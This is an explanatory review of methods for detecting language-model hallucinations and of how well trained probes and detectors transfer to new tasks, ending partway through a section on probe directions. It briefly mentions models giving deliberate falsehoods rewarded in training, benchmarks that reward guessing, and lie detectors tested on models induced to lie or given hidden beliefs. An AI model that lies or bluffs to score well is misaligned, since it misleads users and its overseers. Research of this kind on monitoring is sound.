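# Do Hallucination and Uncertainty Detectors Work on New Tasks and on Questions Humans Cannot Answer?

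## What is an uncertainty detector, and how is it tested?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns from the very large body of writing it was trained on. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. An uncertainty detector, or detector for short, is any method that scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A chatbot can use the score to withhold an answer or attach a warning. In programming, where running a full set of tests is slow, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, treat such a score as a quick filter to apply before the tests.

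Developers usually build a detector using questions whose answers they already have. They collect the model's replies, mark each one right or wrong, and adjust the detector until wrong replies score higher than right ones. But people most want the scores for new kinds of task and for questions that no human can answer, where nobody has done this work. Whether the scores still separate wrong replies from right ones in those cases depends on what caused the model's error and what the detector measures.

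### Where wrong answers come from

Some errors come from missing knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so when the training text doesn't determine the answer, it can change from one run to the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term confabulation for claims like these, which are both wrong and arbitrary.

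Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern predicts them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified version of this case. After next-word training alone, a model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The article also explains why later training does not simply replace the guesses with "I don't know". Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

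Other errors are the same in every sample. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three samples all said that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the correct answer is football. Stable errors are usually explained by falsehoods in the training text, as with common misconceptions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors closely but leaves their cause open. It counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's top answer and fifteen further samples all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. On that evidence, stable errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

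Faulty reasoning is a separate cause of wrong answers. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count even though no fact is missing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and counted correctly. DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts still varied between runs, so an unstable answer does not prove that the model lacked knowledge.

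Finally, a model may produce a falsehood because its training rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues treat these deliberate falsehoods, learned errors and systematic failures of reasoning as separate from confabulation, and they say their method does not address them.

### Kinds of detector

The cheapest detectors use **token probabilities**. A model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and a developer can average the logarithms of these over an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$:

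$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

A low average means high risk. But the average can also be low because the model splits probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", even if it gives no weight to any other city.

**Agreement** methods run the model several times on the same question and measure how much the answers differ. Semantic entropy, proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning before measuring the spread. Agreement methods can work from the text alone, so they suit commercial models whose internals are hidden, but every extra sample requires another run. They also miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because they treat agreement as confidence.

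A developer can also **ask the model**. In P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. In another version, the developer asks the model for a confidence number between 0 and 100. For code, Campos and colleagues have the model answer Yes or No, in one token, to whether a program is correct. They point out that there are then two things to predict, whether the program is correct and whether the model's verdict is correct. These differ when the model rightly rejects a broken program.

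**Probes** are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each layer and token as it produces its output. They add almost no computation because the model computes these vectors anyway, and Campos and colleagues note that developers already deploy them as first-stage monitors. Probes require access to the model's internals.

The remaining family checks the answer against **outside sources**, such as a web search or a set of software tests. A good source can expose an error that the model repeats consistently, which comparing its answers with each other would miss. But in a comparison by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2025), a check built on Google searches ranked trivia answers less accurately than semantic entropy on both models tested. A search can help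 only if someone has already published the answer.

### The linear probe in full

Suppose a developer has $N$ answers from a model. For answer $i$, let $h_i$ be the hidden state at one chosen layer and token, a vector that typically has thousands of entries. Let the correctness label $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probe consists of a weight for each entry, collected in a vector $w$, plus one constant $b$. Its output is

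$$p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $p_i$ serves as an estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary logistic regression. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss, with different labels, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The sum penalizes confident mistakes. When an answer is wrong, the example adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. The last term, whose strength $\alpha$ the developer chooses, keeps the weights small. This matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples, so it can fit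 chance patterns in the sample. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trained their comparison probe on 400 questions per dataset.

After training, $w$ and $b$ stay fixed, so the probe multiplies the hidden state of each new answer by the same weights, whatever the subject. Those weights may not detect errors in general, because training can lower the loss by using any feature that happened to accompany wrong answers in the training set.

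### Tuning without training

Developers can fit a detector to a dataset by choosing its settings, such as which layer to use, even if they never fit any weights. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's outputs, trains a separate probe at every layer and keeps the one that performs best on a development set. Tan and colleagues choose their layer the same way. They also blend in a probe on a second model, choosing the blend from 21 candidate values based on validation results.

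Prompts can also contain labels. Farquhar and colleagues gave P(True) up to 20 worked examples, each marked true or false, so they class it as supervised "in-context". Their own method computes a score without correctness labels, but they still had to choose its settings. They chose ten samples per question after a separate analysis, and for long biographies they picked the model that compares meanings partly because it gave the best results on training data. Choosing a cut-off score for flagging answers also requires labelled examples.

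So trained and untrained detectors differ in degree. Semantic entropy has a handful of settings, while a probe has thousands of weights and can therefore fit far more of the peculiarities of one dataset. The labels can also introduce errors, because in most of these studies another language model decided whether each answer matched the reference answer, the one the dataset records as correct.

### Grading a detector

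Take six answers, each with a risk score from some detector:

| Answer | Correctness label | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.7 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | right | 0.3 |
| E | right | 0.2 |
| F | right | 0.1 |

The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Pairing each wrong answer (A and C) with each right one (B, D, E and F) gives eight pairs. A scores above all four right answers, while C scores above D, E and F but below B. The detector therefore orders seven of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. Random scoring would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

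For example, Kang and colleagues tested detectors on answers the model Llama-3-8B gave to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A small neural network trained on hidden states scored 0.850, semantic entropy 0.799, P(True) 0.727 and the Google check 0.672.

An AUROC should be compared with a simple baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the programming task, before the model has written any code, and has an AUROC of 0.881. Predicting from the length of the task description alone gives 0.657. A detector that uses only length can therefore get a fair part of the way from chance (0.5) to 0.881.

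The figure also depends on which errors the dataset contains. Darshan and colleagues split wrong answers into those that a majority of samples repeated and those that varied. Disagreement among samples separated varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, around or below chance. They acknowledge that part of this gap is circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. When they scored the same groups by differences in wording or meaning across whole responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but appeared in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Probes are less affected by repeated errors. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.92 on varying errors to 0.52 on self-consistent ones, while that of a probe trained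 on the same dataset fell from 0.93 to 0.79.

**Calibration** is how closely a detector's scores match actual error rates, which AUROC doesn't measure because it depends only on the order of the scores. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In the table, the average risk score is 0.47 but only a third of the answers are wrong, so the scores are too high on average. Calibration can also change during a model's development. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards. Developers can correct poor calibration by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed error rates, but the usual methods need labelled answers, so this is another kind of tuning.

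A third grade, **rejection accuracy**, is the accuracy of the answers that remain after refusing the riskiest ones, which is closer to what a user would notice. With all six answers kept, the accuracy is 67%. Refusing A raises it to 80%. Refusing B as well lowers it to 75%, because B was right. Refusing C too raises it to 100% but leaves half the questions unanswered. Farquhar and colleagues average this accuracy over all cut-offs. The average rises with the model's accuracy as well as the detector's quality, so it is a poor way to compare detectors across models.

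Refusing to answer some questions reduces right answers as well as wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 short factual questions twice each and abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. Judging by their scores, wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

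A system needs a threshold to decide which answers to refuse. If the developer of the detector in the table flags every answer that scores above 0.5, this catches both wrong answers, A and C, but also flags one correct answer. On a new task, the detector might rank six answers in the same order but give each a score half as large. The AUROC would still be 0.875, but the highest score would be 0.45, so the same threshold would flag none of the answers.

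Real detectors behave this way to varying degrees. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds for 19 detectors on one dataset and applied them to another. For target shares of wrong answers to catch from 0 to 100%, they found the threshold that met each target on the first dataset and measured how far the share caught on the second dataset was from the target. They then averaged these gaps. For P(True) on Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points with thresholds from other TriviaQA questions and 25.5 points with thresholds from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The threshold doesn't affect how the detector ranks the TriviaQA answers, so the ranking is the same in both cases. Only four of the 19 detectors kept the average gap under 10 points in every combination tested on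 TriviaQA.

How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. A reviewer with time to check only 50 answers out of 1,000 just needs the detector to rank them well by risk. An automatic system that must accept or refuse each answer as it arrives needs a threshold that fits the new task, and setting one requires some labelled answers from that task.

### The two gaps

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues stated the field's aim as a general method that works on "new and unseen questions to which humans might not know the answer". This aim involves two problems. The first is that a detector tuned on a task with labelled examples, such as trivia, may fail on a task without them, such as medicine. A developer who suspects this can pay doctors to mark a few hundred answers, then recompute the AUROC and reset the threshold.

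The other gap is between questions people can answer and questions they cannot. Developers cannot buy labels for the second kind, and without labels they cannot train a probe on those questions, set a threshold for them, or compute any of the grades above in the ordinary way. The evidence in the 2024 article is mostly about the gap between tasks. Its tests used five datasets with reference answers, plus 150 biographical claims that the researchers marked true or false by hand, so people knew the answers to everything in the tests.

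## Does a detector trained on one dataset work on another?

To test transfer, researchers train a detector on one dataset, freeze it, and use it to score a model's answers on another. The best baseline is the AUROC of a detector trained on the new dataset, because the difference between the two AUROCs measures how much performance is lost in transfer. Not every study reports this baseline.

### P(IK), an early test

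One of the first large tests came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". For each TriviaQA question, they drew 30 answers from the model and checked them against the reference answer. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They added one extra output to the model to predict P(IK) and trained it together with all of the model's weights. P(IK) therefore needs more training than a probe, which leaves the model unchanged.

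The largest version (52 billion parameters), trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.928 on arithmetic. Arithmetic errors were easier to predict, and trivia-only training still lowered the score, since a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and story completion together reached 0.987 on arithmetic. The gap between the two versions was larger on other tasks. On writing Python functions, trivia-only training gave 0.687 and the wider training 0.881. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, they gave 0.606 and 0.853. Neither version trained on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but the wider training still raised the AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752.

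Calibration was often poor even where the detector still ranked questions partly correctly. Kadavath and colleagues measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the model knows the answer, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a detector that outputs 0.5 for every question gets 0.25. On LAMBADA, the detector trained on trivia scored 0.431, much worse than the constant guess, because it gave almost every question a low probability. Training on all four tasks lowered the score to 0.108. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, training on more tasks improved calibration, but the detector went from underconfident to overconfident.

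P(IK) might also predict only how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it got right, but the differences were small (0.46 against 0.41 for one model and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other). So the score contains some information about the particular model, though perhaps not much. P(IK) also responds to what is in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question, even though P(IK) was trained only on bare questions.

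### From one set of facts to another

The smallest change of dataset is from one set of general-knowledge questions to another. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The probes used the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. The probes transferred with some success among three datasets that mostly test recall: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts) and a set of questions about film roles.

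Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had already tested transfer between subjects, using statements instead of questions. They built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing 1 with 34 makes it false. They ran each sentence through a language model, trained a small neural network to classify sentences from five topics as true or false based on the model's hidden states, and tested it on the sixth topic. Average accuracy was 83% with Llama-2-7B, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, and 71% with the older OPT-6.7B. Guessing would give about 50%.

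Both averages come from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics. The worst layer gave 71% and 64%. Azaria and Mitchell deliberately tested each classifier only on a topic it had not been trained on, so their figures show that some of what a classifier learns applies to new topics, but not how much accuracy a classifier loses when the topic changes.

A later experiment used narrower subjects and more recent models. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. Like P(IK), the probe makes its prediction before the model has produced any of its answer. Training it takes very little. Average the hidden states of the questions that the model answered correctly to get $\mu_{\text{true}}$, average those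 it got wrong to get $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and subtract:

$$w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a new question and $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. A high score means the model will probably be right.

Across six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, detectors trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA itself, 0.73 to 0.88 on cities, 0.68 to 0.83 on birth years and 0.59 to 0.77 on Olympic medals. Their ranking was therefore about as good on cities and birth years as on TriviaQA.

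The same study shows that a detector's score on the dataset it was trained on poorly predicts its score on another. The researchers trained a second classifier on only the text of the question, converted into numbers by a separate OpenAI model, with no access to the answering model's hidden states. This classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but scored only 0.66 to 0.71 on cities. The text of a trivia question evidently contains many clues to its difficulty, but those clues are partly specific to trivia, while some of what the probe measures carries over.

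Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. This makes the probe's figures harder to interpret, because these replies tended to get the lowest scores. Part of the AUROC therefore comes from predicting refusals, which a user can see without a detector. Orgad and colleagues left refusals out for that reason.

### From facts to mathematics

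Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probe scored 0.78 to 0.86 on plain sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K's word problems, where the model has to work out which calculations to do and then do several in a row. Their description of the GSM8K result as a failure to transfer to arithmetic is therefore too broad.

Training on more trivia questions did not improve the GSM8K score. About 2,560 questions were enough to match the TriviaQA score from the full set of 48,540, but the GSM8K score stayed near chance at every training size. Using a larger model did not help either. Llama-3.3-70B had the best TriviaQA score of the six models and the worst GSM8K score, 0.499. Probes trained on GSM8K predicted GSM8K errors reasonably well, so the hidden states did contain a usable signal about word problems that the direction learned from trivia did not capture.

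A probe that uses only the question is at a disadvantage here, because whether the answer is right depends on steps the model has not yet taken. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies probes later, during the model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out long reasoning and often reach several candidate answers before settling on one. The researchers split this reasoning into chunks, each containing one candidate answer, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark each candidate against the reference answer. They then trained small classifiers on the hidden state at the end of each chunk.

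With the model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these probes transferred well between two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. On MATH, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on MATH. On GSM8K, the MATH probe scored 0.83, slightly above the GSM8K probe's 0.82. On AIME, a difficult competition exam, the GSM8K and MATH probes scored 0.69 and 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME.

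Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer from logic puzzles to mathematics is unstable, but their results are more mixed. A probe trained on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, scored 0.77 on GSM8K, 0.74 on MATH and 0.81 on AIME. Compared with probes trained on the same dataset they were tested on, it scored 0.05 lower on GSM8K, 0.10 lower on MATH and no lower on AIME. Its calibration was much worse than theirs. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the share of answers that were right, measured across groups of answers with similar predicted probabilities. It was 0.17, 0.19 and 0.31 on the three mathematics sets for the logic-trained probe, compared with 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10 for the probes trained on those sets.

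Ranking was also worse when probes trained on mathematics were tested on logic. On KnowLogic, the GSM8K probe scored 0.56 and the MATH probe 0.63, but even a probe trained on KnowLogic scored only 0.67, so there was little room for the score to fall.

Logic-trained probes ranked GSM8K answers far better than trivia-trained ones did. This could be because logic is closer to mathematics than trivia is, or because the logic-trained probes used hidden states from after the working instead of before it. The experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them does not show which difference matters.

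### Across different kinds of task

Orgad and colleagues' ten datasets also included pronoun puzzles, film-review sentiment and mathematics. Most of the transfer scores were above 0.5, and earlier researchers had treated scores like these as evidence that models have one general internal signal of truth. Orgad and colleagues compared the transferred probes with a much simpler detector that needs no training, the lowest score the model gave any token in its answer. The probes rarely beat it.

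The probes did much better than the simple detector when tested on the same dataset they were trained on. On Winobias, a set of pronoun puzzles built around gender stereotypes, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.92 and the simple detector scored 0.53. On mathematics, they scored 0.92 and 0.71. Training on labelled answers therefore helped a lot on the dataset that supplied the labels, but in most cases it helped little on other datasets.

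The experimental setup also favored the probes. For each test set, the researchers chose the layer and token that worked best on that same set, which requires labels from the new task. They also reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards and scored 0.3 counted as 0.7. This is suitable for testing whether the datasets share any signal, but a developer without labels could not tell that the ranking had flipped.

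The successful transfers were mostly within two groups, factual recall and common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth instead of one. They could not explain every result this way, such as why transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics worked better in one direction than the other.

### A high score that came from the task type

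*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors for a different setting, in which the model writes from documents supplied in the prompt. A hallucination here is a claim that the documents do not support. The main dataset, RAGTruth, has human labels for 17,790 responses to three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. The leading detector, ReDeEP, combines measures of how much the model attends to the documents and how much its stored knowledge alters the output. On responses from Llama-2-7B, the two versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.746.

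But the tasks had very different error rates. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and it scored 0.712 without examining any claims.

Pooling the three tasks makes this possible. Many of the pairs compared in computing the AUROC consist of a faulty business description and a sound summary, and a detector can rank such a pair correctly just by telling the tasks apart. When the researchers scored each task separately, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. A linear probe they trained on Llama-2-7B's hidden states identified the structured-data prompts without error, so any detector that uses those states can easily use this cue. The problem also extends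 to larger models. The rule scored 0.776 on GPT-4's responses, where error rates were much lower but still differed between tasks.

The researchers then tested whether detectors transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B. A linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.69 on SQuAD, so the errors were detectable to some extent. Three detectors trained on SQuAD scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on RAGTruth.

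These results are evidence of poor transfer, with two reservations. First, ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD in both the home test and the transfer test, so SQuAD is hard for that detector even without transfer. Second, the labels were made differently. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported passages in long responses, while in SQuAD a language model compared short answers with reference answers. Some of the loss may come from differences in what counts as an error.

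The settings that developers choose for ReDeEP did not always transfer either. On Dolly, another set of document-based responses, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth, using Llama-3-8B. On RAGTruth, switching to settings chosen on Dolly lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.72.

### Hallucination neurons

A detector with fewer parts might be less able to learn such cues. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward layers, are enough to predict hallucinations, "with strong generalization across diverse scenarios". They selected the neurons using TriviaQA and tested them on related question sets.

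Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer between datasets that differ more from each other. They used five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets: TriviaQA, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgments and code vulnerabilities. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's computation, they multiplied its activation by the size of its outgoing weights. They then trained a logistic regression on these estimates, with a penalty that sets most of the regression's weights to zero so that it uses only a few neurons.

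The average AUROC was 0.783 on the training dataset and 0.563 on the others. Classifiers trained on trivia scored 0.861 on trivia, but between 0.51 (code) and 0.63 (moral judgments) on other datasets. AUROC dropped for every model, by between 0.16 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.29 (Phi-3.5-mini). Some classifiers scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank answers backwards. One trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments with Nemotron-Mini-4B, which would count as 0.79 under the scoring rule of Orgad and colleagues. Some individual figures are based on few answers (26 in one case), so the averages are more reliable.

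Law and science were an exception. Classifiers trained on one and tested on the other scored 0.70 and 0.72, and with Mistral-7B they scored 0.87 and 0.85. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields call for structured logical reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice, and the shared format could produce the same result. Across the whole comparison, the datasets differ in task as well as subject. In the finance dataset, for example, the model judges the sentiment of headlines instead of answering factual questions. So the study does not show that a detector trained on trivia would fail on plain factual questions about law or money, and the results on cities and birth years suggest that it might not.

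Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the drop as evidence that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, but their own stability check weakens this interpretation. When they retrained a classifier on the same dataset with a different random seed, the two versions shared on average only 47% of the neurons that either one used. If the selection varies this much within one dataset, different selections on two datasets need not mean different mechanisms. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the original study measured how well classifiers transferred but not how much the sets of neurons overlapped. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by well under one percentage point in three models, so these neurons do not seem to control hallucination, even if they indicate it.

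### The same facts in different words

A detector can fail to transfer even when the subject and the task stay the same. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and a method that finds a truth signal without labels, and concluded that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". In the clearest case, reported by Dubanowska and colleagues, negating the test sentences reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. *Truth is Universal* also takes this failure as its starting point and proposes a classifier meant to transfer more widely.

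When all the training sentences are affirmative, a feature like "true and contains no negation" separates true sentences from false ones as well as truth itself does. Most of the six topics used the same kind of short affirmative template, so the 83% accuracy on new topics could depend on that template.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It proposes a test in which Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters read affirmative statements and their negations on six topics. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because a probe that scored 0.55 on negated sentences would pass but be of little use.

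Azaria and Mitchell themselves tested a milder change of wording by having OPT-6.7B write 245 factual sentences of its own, which three people checked using web searches. Classifiers trained on all six template topics labelled only 56% to 64% of these correctly. Their AUROCs were better, at 0.66 to 0.76, which suggests that much of the error came from the threshold. The classifiers labelled about 70% of the sentences true, but just under half were. Choosing a new threshold on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%. The best threshold was between 0.81 and 0.91 instead of the usual 0.5. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th of 32.

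### How large were the models?

Apart from Anthropic's 2022 models, all the probes and neuron classifiers described here used open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, and most used models of 3 to 8 billion. Outside researchers cannot probe commercial models. The limited evidence on size is mildly encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found that the ranking transferred better as models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama transferred between more pairs of datasets than those on smaller models. But the probes on that Llama model did no better than chance on word problems, and Vaddi and Vaddi found no trend between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

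The closest evidence at a larger scale concerns lying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on a separate group of models trained to have hidden beliefs. The results provide little direct evidence about error detectors, because a lie detector looks for a conflict between what a model states and what it internally treats as true, and an honest mistake involves no such conflict. But they do show that gains with scale on one kind of test may not carry over to another.

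### What pattern do the results support?

The table lists the main results, from changes of subject to changes of task and wording. Figures are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. "Home" is the score of a detector trained on the test task, except where the table names another dataset.

| Move | Study and models | Home | After transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five topics to a sixth | Azaria and Mitchell, Llama-2-7B | not reported | 83% accuracy |
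| Trivia to cities and birth years | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, six models, 7B–70B | 0.73–0.83 (on trivia) | 0.68–0.88 |
| Trivia to simple sums | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, same models | 0.73–0.83 (on trivia) | 0.78–0.86 |
| Trivia to word problems | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, same models | 0.73–0.83 (on trivia) | 0.50–0.60 |
| GSM8K to MATH | Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.84 | 0.80 |
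| Logic to MATH | Zhang and colleagues, same model | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Trivia to Python functions | Kadavath and colleagues, 52B | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Between ten datasets | Orgad and colleagues, four models, 7B–8B | 0.83–0.95 (three datasets) | rarely above a token-score baseline |
| Between six domains | Vaddi and Vaddi, five models, 3B–8B | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth to SQuAD | Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe, Llama-2-7B | 0.69 | 0.51 |
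| Templates to the model's own sentences | Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7B | not reported | 56–64% accuracy |
| Affirmative to negated sentences | Levinstein and Herrmann, classifier of Azaria and Mitchell | not reported | chance accuracy |

A trained detector usually keeps much of its ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong when only the subject changes and the model is still doing the same kind of task, such as recalling a fact. When the task changes, the ranking often falls to near chance. Probabilities and thresholds transfer less reliably, and can be badly off even when the ranking is still good.

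It is hard, however, to know in advance which tasks are similar enough for a detector to work on both. Few people would have guessed that a probe trained on trivia would work on sums but not on word problems, or that adding "not" to a sentence would hurt performance more than changing the topic from animals to companies. Shared skills can explain many of the results, but developers cannot yet use that explanation to predict which new tasks are close enough.

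If people can label answers from the new task, training a new probe may be easier than relying on an old one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a robust probe on as few as 160 labelled trivia questions.

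## Why does a learned detector fail when the task changes?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the model's hidden states, and the direction learned from trivia did not separate right from wrong answers to word problems. Researchers have two main explanations. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that models have a different direction for correctness on each task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and task-specific directions, and that a probe trained on one task learns a mix of the two.

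A developer needs labelled answers from each new task if every task has its own direction. If a general direction exists, a probe could work on unlabelled tasks, but training on a single task is a bad way to find that direction.

### Seven tasks and seven probes

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's answers to seven datasets. These were SQuAD, GSM8K, TriviaQA (here with a supporting passage for each question), NQ and SimpleQA (both general knowledge), BioASQ (biology) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic). An LLM judge marked the answers, and the probes used the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the answer. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but performance dropped a lot between most other pairs of datasets. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini gave similar results.

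To find out why, the researchers compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A\cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

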